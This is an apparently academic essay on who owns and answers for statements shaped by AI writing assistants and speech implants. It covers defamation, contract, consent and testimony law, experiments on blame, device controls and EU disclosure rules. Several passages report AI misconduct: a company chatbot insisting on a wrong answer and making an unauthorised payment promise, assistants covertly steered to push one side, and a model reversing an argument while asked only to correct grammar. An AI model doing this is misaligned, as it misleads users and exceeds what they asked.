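The main objection to basing ownership on endorsement is that the tool may have caused the endorsement. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that people's opinions moved towards those of a biased writing assistant. If the woman endorses the claim about small shops only because her email program suggested it, her endorsement seems a poor reason to call the claim hers. A persuasive enough program could lead her to endorse almost any claim, and could also supply the reasons, which she would repeat in good faith.

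Maslen and Rainey have a partial answer, because their imagined user reflects knowing that the device has influenced what she said. If the woman would abandon the claim on learning how the program came to suggest it, she doesn't own it. But that knowledge may not be enough, since the warnings Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried did not reduce the shift. Requiring the claim to fit her character doesn't help much either. It would rule out a suggestion that clashed with her long-held values, but she already suspected the closure might hurt a few shops, so the stronger claim fits her character nearly as well as the milder one.

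How the user came to endorse the claim may also matter. Fischer and Ravizza make responsibility depend partly on a person's history. Rainey discusses Sharp and Wasserman's related approach to deep brain stimulation, a treatment with implanted electrodes that sometimes seems to change a patient's preferences. They think such a change can reduce the patient's responsibility but doesn't always. Rainey sets these cases apart from speech implants, which leave the user's will intact. A biased writing assistant can change what the user wants to say, so in this respect it may be more like brain stimulation than a speech implant is.

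People get many of their own opinions from others, so the best reply to the objection is that whether a belief is the user's own depends on whether it still responds to reasons. Suppose the woman discovers that someone had set the program to argue against the closure. She reads the best case for the closure and looks at what happened to shops in towns that tried something similar. If good contrary evidence would change her mind, and she keeps the belief because she has looked and found none, it is as much hers as her other opinions are. If she can only repeat the suggested phrase when someone questions it, there is little reason to think that she has adopted more than the wording. This test is more demanding than the one Maslen and Rainey state, but it is a natural reading of their requirement that the reflection be critical.

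If she passes this test next week, she owns the claim from then on, but not from the day she sent the email. Ludwig similarly says that a principal who adopts a spokesperson's words afterwards stands behind them as if he had specifically intended them, but that this doesn't mean he intended them all along. The objection therefore rules out using a later endorsement to prove earlier ownership, but it doesn't show that she can never come to own a claim she first accepted because it read well.

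When a person relies on a speech device, others may have to use the same device to check whether the person endorses what it said. Suppose Harrell's colleague asks whether he approved the budget. If the language model favours "yes" after a question like that, the answer could repeat the original error. He would need a way to answer that the model can't influence, such as looking at one of two buttons.

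## Who answers in law for a machine-shaped statement

A judge has to decide only whether a sentence meets the legal conditions for a particular kind of statement, and doesn't have to settle the philosophical question of whether it was truly Casey Harrell's own. The legal conditions differ for defamation, contracts, medical consent and testimony, so a user whose decoder drops a "not" could be liable in one setting and protected in another.

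### Defamation

In the United States, someone who sues for defamation must prove four things, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*: the statement is a false factual claim that harms their reputation, the defendant published it, the defendant was at fault, and it caused damage. A statement counts as "published" once another person receives it. Suppose the woman writing to her council types "The councillor behind this plan", and her email program suggests "has taken money from developers". She accepts the suggestion and sends the email, but the claim is false.

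Courts first dealt with machine suggestions in cases about search engines. In 2010 a German businessman, R.S., found that Google suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud) when he typed his name. The lower courts rejected his claim because they thought a suggestion meant only that other people had searched for those words, or that the words appeared on linked pages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) disagreed in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). It reasoned that users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name they typed, and that the suggestions were Google's own content because its program had combined the words.

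The court held that Google was at fault only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, so its liability would normally begin once it knew about a violation. It then had to prevent similar violations in future. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that when the case went back to the appeal court in Cologne, the judges found that Google had removed "Betrug" quickly enough.

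A South Australian court reached a similar result by a different route in Duffy v Google, which Skinner (2015) describes. Google had suggested "janice duffy psychic stalker" to people who searched for Janice Duffy. The judge held that anyone who takes a step in communicating a statement can be its publisher, if they intend or know that it will reach someone else, or are careless about whether it will. Programming a machine to compose the words counts as much as composing them. A primary publisher is liable even if it doesn't know what the statement contains, but a secondary publisher is not if it didn't know and couldn't have found out with reasonable care. Google was a secondary publisher, so it became liable only after it had had about a month to act on Duffy's complaint. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2017, according to WILMap's *Supreme Court of South Australia, Google Inc v Duffy*.

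The woman's email differs because Google showed its suggestions directly to the people searching, whereas her email program showed its suggestion only to her. The council received the claim because she sent it. Under the reasoning in Duffy, she is a primary publisher and would be liable even if she had barely read the suggested words. The company behind the email program also took part in the communication, and it knows that people send the suggestions they accept, so the councillor could argue that it is a secondary publisher. But that argument would probably fail if the program had only just composed the phrase and nobody had complained about it.

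There seems to be no reported ruling on an email or text whose sender accepted a predictive suggestion. The closest is a March 2026 decision from Beijing, described in MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (2026). A livestreaming company sued someone over an AI-generated video, and the defendant argued that AI had created it. The court replied that users must check the accuracy of what they publish, and ordered a public apology. The same principle would make someone who sends an email containing a predictive suggestion answerable for it.

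The company that supplies the words can be liable too, particularly when it presents them to readers as information. In May 2026 a Munich court ordered Google not to repeat claims from an AI Overview, a summary displayed with search results, that had falsely linked a publishing house to subscription scams. The court held that the summary was Google's own content (LG München I, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court treated Google as directly liable, without the protection that search engines have until someone notifies them of a clear violation. The court also rejected the argument that readers should have checked the summary. This was an interim order from a lower court, and the Federal Court of Justice will consider the question in another case.

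A court in the US state of Georgia took a more lenient view in 2025, after ChatGPT falsely stated that someone had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that the court dismissed his claim because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the user who received the statement admitted that he hadn't believed it. Tedone (2026) suggests that such disbelief may become harder to assume as people rely more on AI. The court's reasoning would not help the woman, because although her email program may have warned her about mistakes, the council received only a confident accusation in her name.

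A speech implant makes fault harder to assess. Suppose a man tries to say "She did not take the money", but his device says "She did take the money" before he can stop it. He intended to communicate something, so a court that strictly applied the rule for primary publishers might hold him liable even though he meant to defend her. He could reply that he never intended to communicate that statement and was not careless. He would have a stronger defence in the United States, where the claimant must prove fault, if he had used the device with reasonable care. He would lose that advantage if he had seen the error on a screen and played the sentence anyway.

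### Contracts

English and American courts generally judge agreement by what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood, more than by what the speaker privately meant. If Harrell's device changes "I do not accept your offer" to "I do accept your offer", a seller who has no reason to suspect a mistake could probably hold him to the sale.

The seller's case is weaker if he should have noticed that something was wrong. In Hartog v Colin & Shields, an English case from 1939, a firm offered hare skins at a price per pound when it meant a price per piece. The court refused to enforce the deal because the buyer must have realised this was a mistake. A seller who had just received three messages from Harrell objecting to the price would be in a similar position. But knowing only that Harrell uses a decoder should not be enough, or nobody could safely make a contract with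 him.

Liang describes a case in which a company's chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted that it was right and, without anyone's approval, "promised" to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong. The user sued, but the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the promise did not express the company's intent, and that an AI cannot act as a company's agent. The ruling would not excuse someone who picked "Yes, I accept" from a list of AI replies, because they decided to send it.

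### Medical consent

Only someone with the capacity to decide can consent to treatment. Chandler, Van der Loos and colleagues (2022), in *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities*, examine how this might work if devices could decode imagined speech. The usual test of capacity covers four abilities: understanding the relevant information, appreciating the situation, reasoning about it and communicating a choice. A speech implant helps only with the last, but doctors judge the others largely from what the patient says. A language model that turns unclear signals into fluent answers might therefore hide a patient's confusion, and decoding errors might make a lucid patient seem confused.

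Chandler and colleagues warn against assuming that a person who cannot communicate cannot choose. But the standard of communication may need to be higher for more serious decisions. They cite Bernat's view that a decision to stop life-sustaining treatment calls for detailed and repeated discussion, and that "yes" and "no" signals alone are inadequate.

If a device changes "I do not want the operation" to "I do want the operation", the patient has not consented, even though the surgeon heard a clear agreement. Canadian law requires a person's own valid consent for assisted dying and living organ donation, and a doctor who went ahead without it could be committing a crime. The law often protects someone who reasonably but mistakenly believed that the other person had consented, but usually only if they took reasonable steps to check. Chandler and colleagues wrote that the law would have to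 clarify what those steps are for decoded speech. One simple check would be to ask later, "Do you want to refuse the operation?", because a patient whose device is biased towards "yes" would then appear to contradict himself.

Refusing to accept decoded consent could also harm patients by denying them treatment they want. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities commits countries to support people in exercising their legal capacity and to accept AAC in official interactions. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* points out that researchers have proposed speech implants to restore a patient's ability to consent, but the model's contribution may cast doubt on that consent.

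### Testimony

A court needs to know that a witness is competent to testify and that it is receiving her words reliably. The other side must also have a fair chance to question her. Chandler and colleagues describe how an Arkansas court dealt with these requirements in Byndom v. State, a prosecution for sexual assault. The complainant, who had cerebral palsy and intellectual disabilities, used a Dynavox, a computer that spoke words she typed or chose by icon. Before the trial, a rehabilitation worker had asked her yes-or-no questions to find out which statements she wanted ready on the device.

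The trial court excluded the prepared statements as hearsay, a report of something said outside court, but accepted her answers to yes-or-no questions. The defendant appealed his conviction, arguing that he had been unable to cross-examine her properly. In 2001 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the conviction, ruling that using the device was not hearsay because she was present and could answer questions directly with the words she wanted.

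Bradford Smith's app would make the defendant's objection harder to answer, because a lawyer's leading question could influence the replies that Grok offers him. Typing his testimony would be safer, however long it took.

Courts have some freedom to accommodate witnesses who have difficulty communicating. Under the Canada Evidence Act, a witness who has difficulty communicating because of a physical disability may testify "by any means" that makes the evidence intelligible. Chandler and colleagues cite a 2010 Massachusetts decision, In re McDonough, to support the view that accommodating a witness does not necessarily violate a defendant's right to confront her, even if it somewhat affects cross-examination.

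The remaining problem is reliability. Nobody in the courtroom can see whether a decoder has changed "He did not touch me" to "He did touch me", whereas anyone who knows both languages can check an interpreter, and a jury can watch a witness select icons. Prediction adds to the uncertainty, and Chandler and colleagues worry that the result could come closer to facilitated communication, which has produced false accusations of abuse. They suggest having the witness approve or reject each sentence with a separate brain signal.

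Excluding decoded speech altogether would leave some people unable to report crimes against them. In a survey of 40 adults who used augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), 45% had experienced crime or abuse, most often by someone they knew. Courts therefore have a strong reason to test a witness's device before deciding whether to admit her evidence.

The device's records could help show which words the signal supported, but they could also expose the witness to scrutiny that other witnesses don't face. In Ohio, police obtained the data from Ross Compton's pacemaker after a fire at his home, and a cardiologist concluded that his account of escaping was highly improbable. A court rejected Compton's attempt to exclude the data. Lawyers might similarly search an implant's records for sentences its user started but decided not to say.

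### Whom people blame

Jurors decide many American cases, so the outcome may depend on how ordinary people assign blame when software is involved. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had students message a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Each pair had ten minutes to agree on how to rank nine people for five places in a lifeboat. Some students used WhatsApp, while others used Google's Allo, which offered ready-made replies. The partner cooperated in half the conversations and kept disagreeing until time ran out in the rest.

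After the failed conversations, students who had used WhatsApp gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility on average, while those who had used Allo gave 64%. Both groups took a similar share themselves, 16.5% and 20.1%. The Allo users assigned the rest to the AI, although the partner had not used any of its suggestions. After successful conversations, the partner's share was about the same with either app.

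The results suggest that people may partly excuse a speaker when they know AI was available. But only the Allo users could blame an AI, and simply having a third choice may have led them to spread the responsibility more widely. Each of the two groups whose conversations failed also had only 24 people.

A court cannot assign legal fault to an AI, so jurors who blame one must put that blame somewhere else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where they put it in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. They asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice or an AI system that deleted business data. None of the cases involved suggested replies, so the experiment does not replicate Hohenstein and Jung's.

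About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant had originally given the victim 10%, the company running the AI 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. The second time, the participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but lowered the company's to 30%.

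In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. Some of this is expected, because removing one party may increase everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift away from the company in 26 of 95 judgments. A speech implant's user could therefore bear blame that jurors first assigned to his device.

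### Dividing liability

The user's contribution to a sentence is often hard to separate from the device's, so it is more practical to divide liability by asking who could have foreseen the error and who could have prevented it.

| Party | What they could foresee | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| User | That the device makes mistakes, though rarely which ones | Check important sentences and correct errors they notice |
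| Device maker | How often the device reverses a meaning or speaks when it shouldn't | Test for these errors, reduce them and warn users |
| Model supplier | The model's general biases, and its use in speech devices if the supplier sells it for that purpose | Test it for that use and tell the device maker about known faults |
| Carer | That the user is tired, or that the device has been unreliable that day | Postpone a decision, or check a message before passing it on |

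The user will often have the best excuse. Chandler and colleagues note that a person can be negligent in using an unreliable device when harm is foreseeable, even if the harmful words were involuntary. But the law requires only reasonable behaviour, and using an imperfect device will often be reasonable for someone with no other way to communicate.

The maker can test for errors that no user could predict. For example, Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, report that hearing speech can falsely activate an implant. A company that now sells a device without testing for this would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem.

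A model supplier that didn't know about the medical use has a better defence than one that advertised it. The company behind a writing assistant should bear more responsibility if it secretly instructed the assistant to accuse someone. A carer who only charges the device bears little responsibility. But a carer who knows the device has been dropping words all morning, and still tells the surgeon that the patient has agreed, could have prevented the harm more easily than anyone else.

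Some laws hold a company liable without proof that it was careless. Nguyen and colleagues note that the EU will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. The rules cover injury, damage to property and lost data, so they could help a patient whose defective device led to an unwanted operation, but not someone whose only harm is to their reputation. By contrast, Liang reports that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service and require proof of fault.

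How a court divides fault can greatly affect what the victim receives. Suppose a patient has an operation he tried to refuse, and his losses are $100,000. A jury finds the device maker 70% at fault, the model supplier 20% and the patient 10%, because he didn't check his screen. In most American states he could recover $90,000. In the few that apply strict contributory negligence, he would get nothing, because any fault on the victim's part, however small, defeats the claim.

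If each company owes only its own share and the model supplier is bankrupt, the patient gets $70,000 from the maker and loses the other $20,000. Under joint and several liability, he could collect the full $90,000 from the maker. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying this rule to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. It would protect victims when a supplier is bankrupt, but a disabled user who was slightly careless could then owe a third party the entire sum for an error that was mostly the maker's fault.

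## Controls that keep the user in charge of the words

It is fair to blame a user for a wrong sentence only if the device gave him a way to prevent it. Before any words appear, a start signal can give him executory control, which is control over whether the device says anything. While the sentence is forming, guidance control lets him influence its wording, and veto control lets him stop it. Afterwards he can correct, approve or retract the sentence. Casey Harrell has used some of these controls at home for nearly two years, but others exist only as proposals.

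### Starting only when the user means to speak

Harrell's device waits until it detects that he is trying to speak. Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, favour a detector that works separately from the decoder. They cite a 2021 system that caught 98% of a participant's attempts to say a word, though that figure doesn't measure how often the system started when the participant wasn't trying to speak.

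They also suggest a start signal unrelated to speech, such as an attempted hand movement. Researchers have decoded such movements from the same implant as speech and can easily tell the two apart. Harrell already clicks a computer mouse by imagining squeezing his fist. Card and colleagues write that he can adjust how readily the device registers a click, choosing between more accidental clicks and more missed ones.

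Attempting to speak is a fairly clear signal to start, but it is tiring. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* explains that users have to breathe in as if they were about to talk, and many need several breaths for a single word. A device that decoded imagined speech would spare them this effort, but it would have to distinguish sentences they want to say from ones they are only thinking.

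Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied imagined speech in four people with implants, including Harrell. They first recorded brain activity for seven short words. Each word produced a similar pattern whether participants tried to say it, imagined it, heard it or read it, but the pattern was generally weaker when they weren't trying to speak.

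Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder turned them into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. Harrell and one other participant also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, in three sessions of 15 to 29 test sentences each. Error rates ranged from 26% to 54%, so the best accuracy was about 74%, compared with 96.5% when Harrell mouths words silently. The participants preferred imagining because it took less effort, but imagined speech produces a fainter signal, so the language model determines more of the sentence.

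The similarity between attempted and imagined speech also means that a decoder could reveal private thoughts. A decoder trained only on attempted speech identified imagined sentences better than chance. In another test, Harrell and a second participant silently counted shapes of a certain colour. Nobody had told them to count in words, but a decoder limited to numbers produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted.

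When the researchers asked Harrell to think about something verbal, such as a favourite film quotation, a decoder with the full vocabulary produced 22 words on average. It produced about six even when they asked him to clear his mind. Most of the output was gibberish, and Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish it, partly because they couldn't tell whether it represented what participants had thought. Nobody could have followed Harrell's thoughts from this output, but a device needs a reliable lock if it produces words while its user is trying to think of nothing.

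The researchers tried two controls. The first suits devices that decode attempted speech. Average brain activity differs between trying to say a word and imagining it, even in a participant who can move only his eyes, so the researchers trained a decoder on both kinds of speech but labelled the imagined sentences as silence. The decoder output nothing during nearly all imagined speech and decoded attempted speech about as well as before. They tested this only on recordings, so it still needs a live trial.

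That method can't protect people who communicate by imagining speech, because the sentences they want to say are imagined too. The researchers therefore tested an unlocking phrase, "chitty chitty bang bang", which the user imagines before a sentence. One participant completed 80 trials, half of them with the phrase, and the device correctly unlocked or stayed locked in 79 (98.75%). But it got 43% of the words wrong in the unlocked sentences, even with a vocabulary of only 50 words. The participant therefore had good control over whether the device produced a sentence, but very little over the words in it. Scientific American reports that the phrase could also stop transcription, but the experiment tested only unlocking.

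Accidental unlocking would be a bigger problem in daily life than in the trials. The researchers built the language model to treat the unlock phrase as equally likely to be present or absent, which matched the trials, but at home people think privately far more often than they would unlock a device. If the device unlocked by mistake in 1 of every 100 stretches of private inner speech, someone who had 500 such stretches a day would have about five decoded by mistake. A stricter setting would reduce these errors, but the user would have to repeat the phrase more often.

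Harrell's device also has a privacy mode that stops the system from saving his brain activity and sentences, so nobody can search them later. In this mode, the device still decodes what he tries to say.

### Signals that carry an intention to communicate

How much protection a device needs depends partly on which brain signals it decodes. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns in Neural Speech‐Decoding Research* (Sankaran and Chiong, 2026) compares motor decoding with semantic decoding. Motor decoding uses the activity that directs the mouth and tongue, near the end of the process that turns a thought into speech. Semantic decoding uses activity that represents meaning, which comes much earlier. For someone who speaks both English and Chinese, the activity for the concept "woman" should be much the same in either language, but the activity for saying the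 word should differ.

Strong motor activity usually means that someone is trying to speak. Activity that represents meaning is weaker evidence, because it also occurs when people watch a film, listen to a friend or think privately. Sankaran and Chiong argue that anyone judging the ethics of a decoder should ask whether the brain signals it uses reflect an intent to communicate.

Their argument is mainly about how to assess research, but it also has consequences for design. A motor decoder can reasonably treat a clear attempt to speak as permission to start, but a semantic decoder needs a separate signal, such as a hand movement. A semantic decoder should also show the user each sentence before anyone else sees it, because it recovers only the gist of a thought and software supplies the wording.

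Sankaran and Chiong oppose a blanket ban on semantic decoding. A stroke can damage the part of the brain that controls speech movements, which may leave a motor decoder with too little signal. They also don't consider motor decoding completely safe, since the imagined-speech study suggests that private speech can affect motor signals too. Semantic decoding is at a much earlier stage than motor decoding, which is already in clinical trials.

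A person can intend to speak without intending every word that comes out. Someone who says "left" but means "right" intended to speak and made the correct movements for "left", but said the wrong word. Sankaran and Chiong note that designers may have to decide how to handle such slips. A start signal can't detect them, so the user also needs some control over the wording.

### While the sentence is forming

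Designers have made less progress with guidance control. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, a review by van Stuijvenberg and colleagues, found that proposals for it were still largely conceptual in 2024. The closest working example is probably the brain-to-voice system, which lets Harrell adjust his speech as he hears it. But *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* cautions that researchers have not yet established how well this works over long periods of everyday use.

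Sankaran and colleagues suggest that a text device could show its user several likely sentences instead of one. They offer this only as a possible strategy for speech implants, though people who type with their eyes have tested such lists in SpeakFaster.

The device could also underline doubtful words. In the earlier example, Harrell tries to say "can't", but the language model's prior outweighs his unclear signal and the device gives "can" a probability of two-thirds. A rule that underlines every word with a probability below 80% would catch the mistake. But if designers doubled the prior's weight, the probability of "can" would rise to 86% and the word would no longer be underlined. A better rule would underline a word whenever the signal and the prior favour different ones, which would catch the error in both cases. Card and colleagues did not test such marks, so their study can't show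 whether users would notice them in time.

Sankaran and colleagues also propose letting users set the prior's weight themselves. Someone who jokes a lot or speaks in dialect might turn it down, then turn it up when he is tired and his signal is weak. Researchers already adjust this weight when they tune a decoder, so a user control should be easy to build. It may be harder to use well, because a user who lowers the weight will see more small errors on his screen but won't see the reversed meanings he has avoided. Freudenburg and colleagues mention a simpler option, a choice between language models for formal and informal speech.

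Repeating a word could also help, if the device combines the attempts. In Harrell's example, the prior favours "can" by 3 to 1, while each attempt at "can't" favours "can't" by 3 to 2. Two attempts together favour "can't" by 9 to 4, too little to outweigh the prior. Three favour it by 27 to 8, so the device prints "can't". This works only if the device counts the prior once. If it applies the prior again to each attempt separately, it will print "can" however often Harrell repeats himself. The calculation also assumes that the errors in each attempt are unrelated. Sankaran and colleagues recommend combining attempts but don't report testing it.

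Maslen and Rainey propose a veto command that would let the user stop a sentence if the wording still goes wrong, and they argue that it becomes more valuable as the device automates more. But it can't take back what people have already heard. At 150 words a minute, each word lasts 0.4 seconds, so the next word has probably begun by the time the user notices a mistake and reacts. The device could hold its output back for a second or two, but Rainey notes that such commands can add a delay, and a delay would remove much of the advantage of an instant voice.

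### After the words appear

The most useful controls in practice come after the device has produced a sentence. Harrell can read each sentence, correct it and decide whether to have it spoken. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues class this kind of review as executory control, because the user decides whether to release a finished sentence rather than steering it as it forms. Harrell also has a list of recent sentences, so he can replay one or paste it into an email without saying it again.

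Card and colleagues report that their participant changed 12.7% of the words in the sentences he corrected. This shows that he could use the correction screen and found it worth the effort. But they didn't compare conversations with and without the screen, so nobody knows how many misunderstandings it prevented.

Corrections can also make a device more accurate. *X2T* (2022) describes a typing interface that learns from the user's backspaces. In a study of people who selected words with their eyes, it took less than 30 minutes to outperform a version that didn't learn. In a pilot study with one user of a brain–computer interface, its recognition rate for one action rose from 0% to 70.2%.

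*X2T* assumes that the user has a separate way to signal a backspace, such as a button or a tube to sip or puff on. Other correction tools could use the same safeguard, because a "delete that" command sent through the decoder that made the mistake may also be decoded incorrectly.

When a neuroprosthesis speaks instantly, the user may have no time to correct an error before others hear it. Sankaran and colleagues point out that the user may have to say another phrase to correct it. A button that says "That's not what I meant" would be faster and wouldn't depend on the decoder. They recommend quick access to common phrases, and this phrase would be a good one to include.

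Listeners can help by checking an unexpected answer with a second question. But van Stuijvenberg and colleagues add that listeners shouldn't keep doubting an answer the user has confirmed several times. If they did, the user could never tell them anything surprising.

### Controls for writing assistants

The woman emailing her council can already read her draft and delete any part of it, but a suggestion may change her mind while she is reading it. Deleting the suggestion can't undo that, so the more useful controls act before or as the suggestion appears.

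One option is to show suggestions only when the user asks for them. In the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues and Williams-Ceci and colleagues, suggestions appeared automatically, so neither tested whether a request button would reduce the shift in users' opinions. When Sakai and colleagues let employees request email drafts, some chose not to, but those who used the drafts kept nearly all of the wording. A request button therefore seems to protect people who would rather write alone, but may do little for those who press it.

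She could also write her own draft before seeing any suggestions. Röttger and colleagues found that AI distorted readers' impressions less when it worked from the writer's own paragraph, which is some indirect evidence for drafting first. But every participant had written a paragraph, and they still usually preferred the AI's version. So the benefit probably came from giving the model more to work with, rather than from making writers more attached to their own words. The study measured readers' impressions, so it doesn't show whether drafting first protects the writer's opinions.

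The assistant could offer opposing suggestions. After "The closure", the woman might see both "will drive small shops out of business" and "will bring more people to the high street". This would remind her of the other side, and it could reduce the shift in opinion if that shift occurs because people have only one side's arguments in mind. But she wanted to say that a few shops *might* lose trade, and two strong claims could still draw her away from a mild one. The assistant should therefore vary the strength of its suggestions as well as their direction. Jakesch, Williams-Ceci and their colleagues gave each participant an assistant whose suggestions favored one side, so their experiments did not test this idea.

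Williams-Ceci and colleagues and Röttger and colleagues both tested warnings with writing assistants, and the warnings failed in both studies. Neither study tested a warning beside each suggestion, which would appear closer to when the user decides whether to accept it.

A more specific message, such as "This assistant has instructions to argue against the road closure", might work better because the woman would know which suggestions to be careful about. Specific warnings made a chatbot less persuasive, although people still moved towards its view. If the message appeared beside every suggestion, she might stop reading it after the first few.

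### Matching the check to the sentence

Every check takes time. Harrell's sentences average nearly 11 words and take him about 11 seconds each at his usual speed. Pressing one more button with his eyes takes up to a second, adding less than 10%, plus the time he needs to read the sentence. Across all 183,060 sentences, the extra presses would take at most 51 hours, out of more than 3,800 hours of use.

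The total delay is modest, but each pause comes when someone is waiting for him to speak. Scientific American reports that one participant in the imagined-speech study was thrilled that he might be able to interrupt people again. If he had to approve every sentence first, he would often miss his chance and so have less control over when he speaks.

Harrell also has more to check when he is tired, because his device then makes more mistakes. Card and colleagues did not study fatigue systematically.

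Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest that designers first decide what a device is for. People use speech instrumentally, to get something done, and expressively, to show others what they think and feel. Checking each sentence may be acceptable when a user is communicating a decision but would spoil a spontaneous conversation. They also suggest letting users switch settings. A user might choose fast speech with few checks while a carer helps him get dressed, then a slower mode with more control to discuss a medical procedure.

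Freudenburg and colleagues instead suggest that accuracy may matter more than speed for instrumental speech, such as telling someone about care needs. The two recommendations seem to conflict because "instrumental" includes both asking for a jumper and refusing an operation. The harm from errors in expressive speech varies just as much, since a clumsy joke does less damage than a garbled apology to a brother. The distinction between instrumental and expressive speech helps explain what the user wants from a conversation, but the amount of checking should depend on how much harm an error or a delay would do.

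| What the user is saying | If the sentence is wrong | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| A remark about the weather | The listener may look puzzled | None, since he can correct it later |
| A joke among friends | The joke falls flat | None, since a delay would spoil it too |
| An email to an employer | The error may stand in his name for days | Reading the draft before sending it |
| An order to pay a large bill | He may not get the money back | Reading the sentence, then approving it with a separate signal |
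| Consent to surgery | The harm may be permanent | Two confirmations by independent routes |

Sankaran and colleagues similarly suggest a separate signal for endorsing high-stakes messages, but they do not claim to have tested it. Sankaran and Chiong want users to help decide how to balance fluency, accuracy and proof of intent, and how far language models should complete or correct what users say.

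Two confirmations are much safer than one only if they can't easily fail for the same reason. Suppose a decoder turns "no" into "yes" once in 20 answers, and a pair of eye-controlled buttons registers the wrong choice once in 50. If the errors are unrelated, a patient who wants to refuse surgery will appear to agree through both once in 1,000 times. Asking twice through the decoder could be far less safe, because the same bias could cause both errors.

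The disadvantage is that the two routes will give different answers in about 7% of these cases, and the surgeon will have to ask again. That matters little if the operation can wait. But the same patient shouldn't have to confirm a message that he can't breathe, because a delay could kill him, while a false alarm might only send his carer across the house unnecessarily.

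## Rules for attribution and disclosure

Confirmation buttons and correction screens help the person using a device, but other people usually can't see them. The councillor reading the woman's email doesn't know that a program suggested most of one sentence, or whether anyone set the program to oppose road closures. These gaps call for different disclosures. A supplier can tell users how it has steered a tool, and a user can tell her audience that she used one.

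### Telling the user and telling the audience

If the woman knows that her assistant has instructions to argue against the closure, she can turn it off, or read the case for the closure before she writes. But general warnings have done little so far, perhaps because writers think the benefits are worth it. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, writers' average tolerance rating was 35 for seeming more politically extreme and 81 for seeming clearer. A user who is told about a slant can decide whether to accept it, but she may well use the slanted text anyway.

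More specific information seems to work better, at least with chatbots, which became less persuasive when a card showed users their purpose and instructions. However, a supplier can only disclose a slant it knows about. If a model is biased against road closures because its training text was, the supplier has no instruction to disclose.

Telling the audience has other limits. If the woman adds "Written with AI assistance" to her email, the councillor still can't tell whether the software fixed her spelling or supplied her main claim, and she still has to defend that claim if he challenges it. He would learn much more from "My email program suggested the point about small shops", especially if 200 residents had sent him the same argument. Otherwise, he might conclude that they had all thought of the problem independently, when many had accepted the argument from the same assistant. They may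 all sincerely agree with it, but their emails are weaker evidence of what residents had noticed for themselves.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets transparency rules for AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the article, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The Act places duties on providers, who put AI systems on the market under their own name, and on deployers, who use them professionally, but a resident writing to her council is neither a provider nor a deployer.

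Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that it is one. The guidelines place autocompletion outside this duty. The duty does cover chatbots, but the provider doesn't have to tell users that it has instructed the chatbot to argue for one side, so Article 50 does little to inform them about how a tool is steered.

Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, even when the content is partly human. They don't have to mark standard editing, or output that doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. They would have to mark a paraphrase that changes the meaning, but not a correction of "buisness". The exemption seems to depend on what the system does rather than on what the user requested. Claude Haiku nearly reversed a student's argument when asked to correct the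 grammar, and that version would probably have needed a mark.

The woman's sentence is a borderline case under this rule. According to the European Commission, short outputs such as single words need no mark. A program that offers "will" to someone who means "might" is therefore exempt, even though it turns her suspicion into a prediction. "Will drive small shops out of business" is seven words long, and the guidelines don't give a word limit. The phrase would also be difficult to mark, and the Act requires marking only as far as it is technically feasible. A text watermark is usually a statistical pattern in the choice of words, which a short phrase can't reliably carry, and a label in the file's metadata can be lost when someone copies the text.

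The councillor would find even a working mark only if he suspected something and ran a detector. He would then learn how the text was produced, but not who takes responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, providers shouldn't process information about a text's creator for this purpose.

Deployers who publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public about matters of public interest have a separate duty to label it visibly. The woman's email is private correspondence, so it needs no label. She still wouldn't need one if she posted it on a neighbourhood website as a private citizen, because the Act exempts purely personal use. A newspaper would be a deployer, and the European Commission gives as one example an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision.

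The newspaper can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check or a quick approval isn't enough. If AI substantially rewrites the text after the editor has approved it, the exemption no longer applies. The newspaper should also publish contact details for whoever is responsible.

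An article written entirely by AI can therefore appear without a label if an editor has checked it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. This fits the view of assertion as a commitment, since a reader who doubts a claim needs someone who will defend or withdraw it. But fact-checking is a poor way to detect slant, because every point in a one-sided article can be accurate.

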